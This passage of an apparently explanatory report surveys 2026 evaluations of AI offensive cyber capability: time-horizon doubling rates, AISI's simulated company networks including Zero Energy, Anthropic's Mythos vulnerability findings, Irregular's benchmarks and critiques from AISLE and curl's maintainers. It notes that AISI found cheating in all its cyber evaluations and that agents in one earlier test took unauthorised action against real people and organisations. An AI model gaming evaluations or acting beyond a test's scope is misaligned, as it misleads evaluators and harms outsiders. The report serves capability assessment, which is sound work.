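If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year. It becomes about 2.8 times as long in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and about 5.9 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 8 and the faster one by about 34. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and more than nine hours at the faster one.

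In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* called this an upper bound, so AISI already thought the horizon might be doubling faster. In February 2026, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.7 months.

The two estimates are not directly comparable, so this revision does not show that progress became almost twice as fast over that winter. The chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to early 2023, whereas the February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Leaving out the earlier, slower period would shorten the doubling time even if no new model had appeared. AISI also relied on experts' estimates of task length for the earlier chart, while its later work included measured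 times for some tasks.

The February figure does not depend much on any single model. AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of between 7.6 and 5.3 times a year. Even the slowest of these rates is well above the 2.8 times a year implied by the November estimate.

### The models that outgrew the test

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI published their results in May 2026, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported them that month. AISI said it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

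Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 with a horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, reaching eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5, and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its time. But even if the best model of September 2025 had a horizon of one hour, reaching eight hours at the same rate would have taken about 14 months.

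The tests were too easy to show how far the two models exceeded the trend. AISI needs tasks that a model sometimes fails to find its horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. If a model solves everything up to that length, a horizon of 15 hours fits the results about as well as one of several days. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the token limit, and it also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, AISI could no longer calculate horizons.

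Six tasks are also too few to establish an 80% success rate. A model that reliably solves 80% of tasks of this length and never solves the other 20% would have about a 26% chance (0.8 to the sixth power) of solving all six tasks if they were chosen at random. A perfect result therefore shows that the model is good at long tasks, but hardly distinguishes 80% reliability from 95%. AISI also has only a few human timings for the six tasks, so their lengths are uncertain.

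AISI does not seem to have published a new cyber time horizon since May. It has turned to harder simulated networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two models had solved the hardest one. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes models from before Mythos Preview, and applying it to models from late 2026 is extrapolation.

Other tests have the same limit, including OpenAI's retired puzzles and ExploitBench, on which Astra had a perfect score. In Irregular's suite of 22 challenges, which cover network attacks, exploitation and avoiding detection, Astra solved 20 at least once. Counting a single success is generous, but with only two challenges unsolved, the suite can't show much improvement in the next model. ExploitGym still leaves plenty of room for higher scores, since even GPT-6 Cyber scored only 48.5%.

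### Time horizons from other researchers

In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) describes an earlier estimate, made in June 2025. He applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks, giving each model only one attempt per task, and found that task horizons doubled about every five months. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. It found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. A larger budget raised the figure from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

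For comparison, AISI used METR's data on software engineering to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Software engineering is a broader skill than hacking, but the two have much in common.

| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | From early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
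| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | Up to June 2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software engineering | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The estimates agree much more closely on how fast the horizon is growing than on how long it is. For mid-2025, Peters put the 50% horizon at six minutes, while the *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at more than an hour. The tasks, tools and number of attempts can evidently change a horizon tenfold, so a statement such as "models can now do three-hour hacking tasks" means little unless the reader knows which test was used. The growth rate is more reliable, because a test that is too easy or too hard by a constant factor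 changes every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

### Objections to the tests

Players of a capture-the-flag puzzle know that it has a solution, and finding the flag confirms that their attack worked. Someone searching real software may find nothing after weeks, and has to decide which suspicious code to keep investigating. Puzzle scores probably overstate how well a model would do without these hints, though Astra found zero-days in real products, so at least one recent model can succeed without them.

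Models may also have been trained on the answers, because players in public hacking competitions often publish their solutions. This is a serious problem for public benchmarks, and OpenAI suspected it in Astra's ExploitBench results. Memorisation is a weaker explanation for AISI's series, because AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks. It would also have to explain why models from several developers improved steadily over more than two years.

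The length of a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. AISI acknowledges that models do poorly on some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, yet it failed in more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks, for which AISI usually allows 20 times as many tokens. Some expert tasks may require rare knowledge without taking long, or the two results may come from different selections of tasks. Either way, a model with a time horizon of many hours may still fail at tasks that take an expert less time.

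The shortage of long tasks casts more doubt on the jump in spring 2026 than on the trend before it. Earlier models failed often enough for AISI to measure them, and its estimate barely changed when it left out any one of them. The jump also appears in the expert scores, where GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.4 by at least 16 percentage points. The size of the jump remains uncertain, but a few unusually easy long tasks are unlikely to have produced all of it.

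Different teams chose different tasks and still found that time horizons had recently been doubling every four to six months. This is good evidence that models have become much better at separate hacking tasks. But the studies share a method and many of the same models, so they could all have the same weakness.

The absence of defenders is one such weakness. A model that tries thousands of passwords may get the flag in a test, but a company's systems might lock the account after ten attempts and alert the security staff. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, even in the simulated networks. By December 2026, AISI had added automated protection to the machines in its hardest network, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack.

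## Tests on simulated company networks

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that AISI stopped relying on adapted public hacking puzzles and began to build its own networks because the puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and hardly represented the monitoring that defenders use.

A model might break into a file server and find a backup account's password, which is useless on that server but would open a machine that the model examined two hours earlier and gave up on. A puzzle could test whether the model finds the password, but a cyber range also tests whether it remembers the other machine and goes back to it.

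AISI has experts build its ranges as networks of machines, services and flaws that an intruder must get through in sequence. The intruder starts with access to the network, so the early ranges tested the later stages of an intrusion (gaining privileges, moving between machines and reaching the goal) much more than the break-in.

Ranges take far more work to build than puzzles, so testers have only a few, and the quirks of a single network can affect the results a lot. AISI had help from SpecterOps, a US security company. According to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the company also sells dozens of ready-made attack scenarios to organisations that test AI, so it gains from demand for these tests.

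### The Last Ones

In early 2026, AISI published a comparison of seven models on two ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that the attack would take people about 20 hours, or a little under 40 minutes per step on average. Leading models could already do many separate tasks of that length, so the harder part was doing 32 in a row.

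In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps. A real intruder who got that far might already have stolen something valuable.

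GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish, also in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in six of ten. As in the invented seven-step attack, small gains at each step compound. Over 32 equally hard steps, raising the success rate at each from about 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. A larger computing budget might also have helped, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

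From the three successes, AISI drew the narrow conclusion that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had gained access to the network. The range had no defenders or defensive software. AISI had also built in the flaws, so a route to the goal certainly existed.

### Cooling Tower

The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, the computers that run pumps, valves and other physical equipment. An attack on such a system can stop a factory or damage machinery, so this range is more relevant to the catastrophes described in the developers' policies than a simulated office network is.

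Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in AISI's April tests. AISI reported that the model got stuck in the IT part of the network, before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure is little evidence of how well it would have handled that equipment. The result may still reassure the owner of a plant with a similar layout, where an intruder must cross the office network to reach the pumps. But that reassurance lasts only until models get better at crossing office networks, the skill that improved most in AISI's later tests.

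### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

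The company's network has three separate systems of accounts and permissions: one for the business, one for managing the network and one for research. Administrator's rights in one of them do not automatically bring rights in the others. Help Net Security lists some of the protections:

- Staff sign in through a central service.
- Administrators have a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work.
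- The machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, which makes it harder to forge or read.
- Automated security software runs on the machines and looks for signs of attack.

Each model started with no login details, on a machine connected to the network. The model had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network and prove it by recovering the scrambled password of the main administrator account. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints.

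The largest change from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route to the goal. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the network in its abstract as "threat-modelled", meaning that its designers worked out the likely attacks beforehand and built defences against them. A model had to find a weakness that the designers had missed or could not remove.

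Without a planted route, a success is more impressive and a failure is harder to interpret. A model that fails on a range with a planted route has missed a way in that certainly existed. Until a model succeeded on Zero Energy, AISI could not tell whether the models were too weak or the network was secure.

### What the three models did

AISI tested three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and two that it had rated Critical.

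| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports that a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of a fault in AISI's infrastructure. Leaving it out is reasonable, since the fault had nothing to do with the model. Even if it counted as a failure, the success rate would be 92%.

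The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines gave the time as five hours, including that of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, but the median run took nearly three times as long. A five-hour attack can finish overnight while the office is empty, but a 15-hour one probably overlaps with somebody's shift unless it starts at the weekend.

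GPT-6 Astra already had a 100% success rate, so GPT-6.2 Astra, about two months later, could not improve on it. The median time fell by 64%, however, and the median cost by 61%. A table that recorded only successes would not show this improvement, but it would matter to an attacker with many targets, who could try about two and a half networks for the former price of one. These costs cover only the use of the model, not the people who prepare the attack or the price of gaining initial access to the network.

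The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about how the defended systems behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security adds that the work drew on cryptography and operating system internals. The earlier ranges may never have required this behaviour, since a model could follow a planted route instead of doing original research.

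The Astra models' success showed that the network could be broken into, which made Sol's failures informative. But a pass-or-fail result does not show how close Sol came. It may have got stuck at the start, or failed each time at a single obstacle near the end.

### A range that AISI expected to last

Models solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would do so. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

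The prediction failed even though AISI had been raising its forecasts all year. The Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* (cursdeguvernare.ro) cites AISI as saying that models had advanced faster than the raised forecasts too. GPT-6 Astra was released about five months after Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones.

The time it takes to build a range has become a problem. AISI began its harder ranges after the April result, and Zero Energy took five months of work, so it cannot have been finished before September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of that month, which means a model able to solve the range was probably on the market before the range was ready.

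AISI's failed forecast is good evidence of surprising progress, because its specialists had tested more models than almost anyone and had strong reason to build a range that would stay useful. However, the forecast was for the network AISI planned to build, and the one it used for testing had an easier starting point.

### The configuration error

AISI had intended the models to begin outside the company's protected systems and break into an exposed machine first, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal services directly. Mathur quotes AISI's researchers as saying that the models therefore began "from a position of assumed compromise", though they still had no login details.

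Security firms often test real companies from the same position. They assume that an employee will eventually open a malicious attachment, and test how much damage an intruder could then do. Zero Energy remains useful as a test of that kind, but it doesn't show that either Astra model could have broken in from outside, which was part of what AISI had set out to measure.

The error does not explain the difference between the models, because Sol presumably ran on the same network with the same faulty router and still failed every time. The comparison with The Last Ones also remains valid, because that test too starts after the intruder has gained access to the network, and the later range still had stronger defences and no planted route.

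The error left the network less well protected than its design suggested, though it arguably also made the test more realistic, because real companies misconfigure routers too. On a range without an intended solution, every successful route is unplanned, so the testers have to judge which routes a well-run company's network would also have. AISI decided to remove this error, and it plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from two starting positions, one outside and one inside.

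Such checks matter more because models often take shortcuts. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The models had no instructions about which route to take, so using the router error was not cheating in the ordinary sense. But a tester who looked only at the recovered password would not have known that the models had skipped a stage.

### What else made the network easier

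The lack of human defenders is probably the most important of the other limits. The automated security software could react to what it recognised, but nobody watched the network, investigated strange behaviour or disconnected a machine. A security team would have had 15 hours to notice something during GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, and almost two days during GPT-6 Astra's. Experiments on defended systems are likely to leave traces, so a competent team might have stopped some of the runs. It is unknown how many, because the models had no opponent to hide from and might have been more careful if they had.

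AISI also had to switch off virtualization-based security, a Windows protection that keeps sensitive data such as login secrets apart from the rest of the operating system. It did not work well with the layers of virtual machines on which the range ran. Switching it off could have affected the results, since the models' goal was to recover a login secret. AISI would need to repeat the test with the protection on to find out whether it would have blocked or delayed the models.

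The machines had only the patches available before September 2026. A company that installed updates promptly would have had fewer known flaws by the time AISI published its results. But many organisations are months behind on patches, so this limit weakens the claim that the models can break into well-maintained networks more than the claim that they threaten ordinary ones.

The network's size and design could have made the test either easier or harder than an attack on a real company. Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services for logins, software and security. A large network takes longer to explore, and a cloud provider may notice an intruder that its customer would miss. But real companies also have forgotten servers, old accounts and employees who can be deceived. Zero Energy had none of these, so the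 models had fewer weaknesses to exploit than they might have found in a real network.

The goal was also narrow. The models had to recover one password, and did not have to find the valuable research, copy it out unnoticed or keep their access for weeks. An administrator's account would make much of this easier, but an attacker with the right to read the data would still have to steal a large amount of it without being detected.

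AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so anyone using the public versions would also have to get past refusals and monitoring. AISI ran the tests without internet access and monitored the models separately to keep them within the test range. Earlier in 2026, agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### What "a floor, not a ceiling" means

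AISI called its findings a conservative estimate of the two models' abilities, "a floor, not a ceiling". The estimate is about what the models can do, so it doesn't contradict the earlier point that some conditions made the test easier.

The result is a lower bound on what the models can do against this network as AISI configured it, because they could do better with improved scaffolding, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding them. Both models also succeeded in every completed run, so we can't tell from this test how much harder a network they could have managed.

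The result is not a "floor" for what the models can do against a real, defended company. An alert security team, current patches and a correctly configured router might each reduce the success rate, and nobody has measured by how much.

The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", which is a weaker claim than a forecast that the acceleration will continue. The models' progress from one range to the other shows a large advance, but it can't be used to measure the speed of that advance because the ranges differ in defences, size and design. AISI could measure speed on the separate tasks, using the time horizon, until the models became too capable for those tasks.

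### Another tester's networks

Irregular, a company that tests AI models, supplied some of the evidence for Astra's Critical rating. Its CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including planning, adapting and recovering from failures. Irregular reports average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, a smaller increase than on Zero Energy, where the two models scored 0% and 100%.

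The two results are compatible. Zero Energy is a single target, so a model that improves steadily can go from never succeeding to always succeeding once it gains the last skill it needs. Irregular averages over ten scenarios of varying difficulty, so the average rises gradually as a model masters a few more. A single hard range is good for showing that models have reached a certain level of skill, but a set of scenarios is better for estimating how much they have improved.

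Irregular's figures also show that Astra could complete a wider range of attacks than Sol and was more reliable on those it could complete. If each scenario had the same number of attempts, Astra succeeded about 66% of the time on the nine scenarios it could do at all, and Sol about 45% of the time on its six.

Alarming results increase demand for Irregular's tests, which is a reason for some caution. But Irregular also published both models' failures on its hardest challenges, which a company trying to make the models look as dangerous as possible would be unlikely to do. AISI, a government body with no product to sell, found a larger difference between the same two models.

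Neither set of results shows which developer has the most dangerous model. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the tests showed that the Astra models were far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. This may be true, but AISI's published results for Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models. Mythos Preview was also about eight months old by December, and Anthropic had released several successors. AISI says it expects to test other developers' models on its ranges.

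### What AISI and the NCSC conclude

AISI concludes that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can on their own take over a simulated, hardened company network with no known attack path. It says that such models will help attackers automate intrusions, but that important barriers remain. An attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards, gain access to the victim's network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. AISI tested the models acting alone and did not measure uplift, meaning how much they would help a human attacker.

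Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, described similar limits in a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine quotes him warning that the results do not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". They also provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

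Haigh nevertheless went further than AISI, saying it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. His view relies on both the test and what the NCSC knows about the security of real organisations, many of which may be less well protected than Zero Energy was. If a model can take over a network that specialists spent five months designing and securing, a neglected network with no night-time monitoring is unlikely to be safer.

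The argument is plausible, but the models started inside Zero Energy, while an intruder has to get into a company first. This difference may be small for many companies, because criminals already gain access with stolen passwords and deceptive emails. Haigh's "some share" is also a modest claim, since a small fraction of badly protected companies would be enough to make it true. He did not estimate the size of that share.

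Zero Energy resembles the second test for OpenAI's Critical threshold more closely than AISI's earlier ranges did, because the models had no hints and no planted route. That test is a novel attack carried out from start to finish with only a high-level goal. cursdeguvernare.ro presents the models' original research as support for OpenAI's assessment.

It strongly supports the "novel strategy" part of the test. Support for the "start to finish" part is weaker, because the router error let the models skip the first break-in, and a network without virtualization-based security or human defenders may not count as hardened under a strict reading. AISI's planned test from outside the network could show whether the models can make the first break-in, but it would not resolve whether the network counts as hardened.

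## Tests on real software

AISI planted no route through Zero Energy, but it still built that network for a test. Other testers ask models to find unreported flaws in programs that people already use, such as browsers, databases and phone software.

Finding an unknown flaw in real software is stronger evidence of capability than solving a puzzle, because the model cannot have memorised the answer or known that there was one to find. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's account of its own tests, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say they moved to unknown flaws partly because the model might have memorised answers to known ones. When they had it exploit published flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, it sometimes referred to walkthroughs that other people had published.

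The results are much harder to score than those from puzzles with an answer key, though, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. If a model reports ten, the tester can't tell whether it missed two or two hundred. Someone also has to check that the ten are real. This is easy for errors in how a program handles memory, because a standard tool detects them as the program runs. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs from Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, and all of them were real. Confirming a flaw like a missing permission check is harder, because an expert has to work out what the program was supposed to allow.

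People also disagree about severity. If a flaw crashes a program only when the user has chosen three unusual settings, the person who reports it may call it a vulnerability, while the person who has to fix it may call it an ordinary bug. Comparing models is also difficult. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that what a model finds depends on the choice of program, the timing, the tools and luck, and that a flaw is useless for testing discovery once it is public.

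### What Anthropic found with Mythos Preview

In the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, a small team at the company used the model to search open-source programs and some closed-source ones for security flaws. The team put each program on a machine without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check possible flaws, and then wrote either a report or a statement that it had found none.

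Many copies of the model worked in parallel. The team gave each copy a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain something interesting. Another copy then screened the reports and threw out the trivial ones. Anthropic had used the same simple scaffold in its earlier searches, so new tools are unlikely to explain much of the difference from Opus 4.6.

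Carlini and colleagues report flaws in every major operating system and browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, would let an outsider crash a machine over the network. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, and Anthropic thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

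Anthropic says it found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, but the model assigned most of those ratings. Security professionals hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 reports by then, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic calculated that if the remaining reports were as good, they would include more than a thousand critical flaws. However, Anthropic sends its reviewers the most severe findings first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample, and the rest could include more weak reports.

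### From finding flaws to exploiting them

The largest difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs in web pages, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits only twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded 29 more times. Both models worked on a test version of the browser without its sandbox and some other protections, so none of these exploits could have taken over an ordinary user's computer on its own.

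In a second comparison, Anthropic ran each model once on roughly 7,000 places where about a thousand open-source projects accept input. It graded the worst crash in each run from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also caused ten crashes in the top grade, all in fully patched software, while Opus 4.6 caused none.

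Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes, while cases of full control rose from zero to ten. This fits with what Anthropic wrote the following month in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), that it had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing details of the others would have helped attackers. For some of those, Anthropic instead published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had that exact file in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Until then, as it admits, the hash doesn't show what the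 file contains, and the file could be empty.

Anyone can inspect the patched flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, so there is no serious doubt that the model can find old flaws in well-tested programs. The only evidence for the total number of flaws and the Firefox comparison is Anthropic's own account.

### Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular designed FrontierCyber to make tests on real software repeatable. Each challenge fixes the version of the software or device and the model's starting access, tools, budget and goal, such as reading a protected file on a phone. Irregular doesn't plant a flaw or suggest a route. It does hide a string that the model can obtain only by reaching the goal, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked.

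When a challenge has no planted flaw, Irregular cannot know how hard it is. It estimates the difficulty beforehand from factors such as the program's defences, how closely experts have examined the code and how many steps an attack would probably need. Real software also changes as its makers patch it, so Irregular compares models only on the same "snapshot" of the test, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

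The table shows the success rates that Irregular reported in September 2026 for this test and its two other suites.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (long attack scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
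| Atomic Challenges, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra and Sol both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the overall score is more reliable than the scores for each difficulty level. Astra solved 38% of all the challenges and Sol solved 15%. Irregular says Astra's successful runs would have cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token, so more computing power does not seem to explain Astra's higher score.

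The zero scores in the elite group are weaker evidence of inability than they appear, because a model with a 20% chance of solving each of the group's seven challenges would still fail them all about a fifth of the time.

FrontierCyber includes older software with published flaws, so solving a challenge does not always mean finding a new flaw. Astra did find zero-days, which OpenAI counted towards its Critical rating, but sometimes under favourable conditions. When Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, and a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a way to change or delete text messages, but only from an app that already had permission to read them.

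The second suite, Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, uses simulated networks with monitoring tools that respond to an attacker and simulated employees whom a model can try to deceive. In some scenarios, the model must find a password in a recorded meeting. Unusually, scores on this suite can be compared between developers, as Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. If the suite did not change between June and September, Astra was well ahead of both, while Sol was about level with Mythos Preview.

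Astra was hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection, the third part of the Atomic Challenges. This skill matters most against an alert security team, which Zero Energy lacked. If the result holds more widely, Astra's advantage over Sol would be smaller on a monitored company network.

Irregular writes that it "worked with OpenAI" on the evaluation, and it thanks the company for its commitment to testing. It does not say who paid for the work or whether OpenAI could review the results before publication. Because the evaluation was done in cooperation with the developer, it is weaker than an independent audit.

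### Could small models have found the same flaws?

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws, disputed the importance of Mythos Preview within days of its announcement. Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the value lies in the software and expertise around the model, which are used to choose where to look, check the findings and write the patches. AISLE extracted the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight.

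All eight models, the smallest of which cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected the flaw in a FreeBSD function that had been the main example in Anthropic's announcement. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model explained it fully and another came close, but a third, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort concluded that cyber capability is "jagged", with no model best at everything. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that a second study had also reproduced most of the analyses Anthropic had showcased, using small open models.

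One objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part. A program can have hundreds of thousands of files, and the small models saw only the function with the flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, adds that the models got detailed context and hints. Fort had acknowledged that his experiment did not test whether they could find and exploit the flaw by themselves. He thinks that a good system narrows the search anyway, and that many adequate models searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

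That argument works only if the adequate models can recognise code that has no flaw. After a reader raised this problem, AISLE gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. At that error rate, checking a program with 5,000 functions, one of them flawed, would produce more than 3,300 false alarms. The actual number would probably be lower, since a freshly repaired function looks more suspicious than an ordinary one, but somebody would still have to sort through a long list. Fort accepts this and sees it as another reason why the surrounding system matters.

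AISLE's results with its full system are better evidence for Fort's position. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he reports that the system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own search there. In a reply to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he also claims that it found six confirmed zero-days in curl, a tool for transferring data, after Mythos had found one. These results show that Mythos missed some flaws, but not that small models can replace it, because AISLE's system uses a range of models, which have included Anthropic's.

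### What Mythos found in curl

curl was a demanding target. Billions of devices use it, and its developers had already scanned it with several AI tools, which led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. The access never arrived, and in the end somebody else ran the scan and sent him the report.

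The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, writes that his team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with very few false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools.

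He cautioned that this was only one program, that earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs, and that Mythos might be a little better than those tools. He also thinks that all modern AI models are good at finding flaws, and that any project that has not used them probably has a great many left to find.

Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos could have found there. Later discoveries make me doubt that curl was so nearly free of flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, the next version fixed 18 vulnerabilities that a community effort had found after the Mythos scan. One was 25 years old, so it was almost certainly in the code that Mythos had examined. In October, Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced another 22, including the first high-severity one since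 2023. He did not say whether the person who reported that one had used AI. A single scan evidently finds only some of what a model, or anyone else, could find with more attempts.

curl also provides a clear example of the dispute over severity. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent the developers 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports this verdict:

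- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was the wrong way round, and its proposed repair would have created the flaw it warned about.

By Stenberg's standard, 11% of the claims were right, though 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. The gap is partly due to curl having recently adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability. In April, reviewers hired by Anthropic had agreed with the model far more often, but they saw different reports and did not have to maintain the software afterwards. Anthropic does not seem to have said which model the service uses, so the 11% cannot be treated as a score for Mythos.

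### XBOW's mixed verdict

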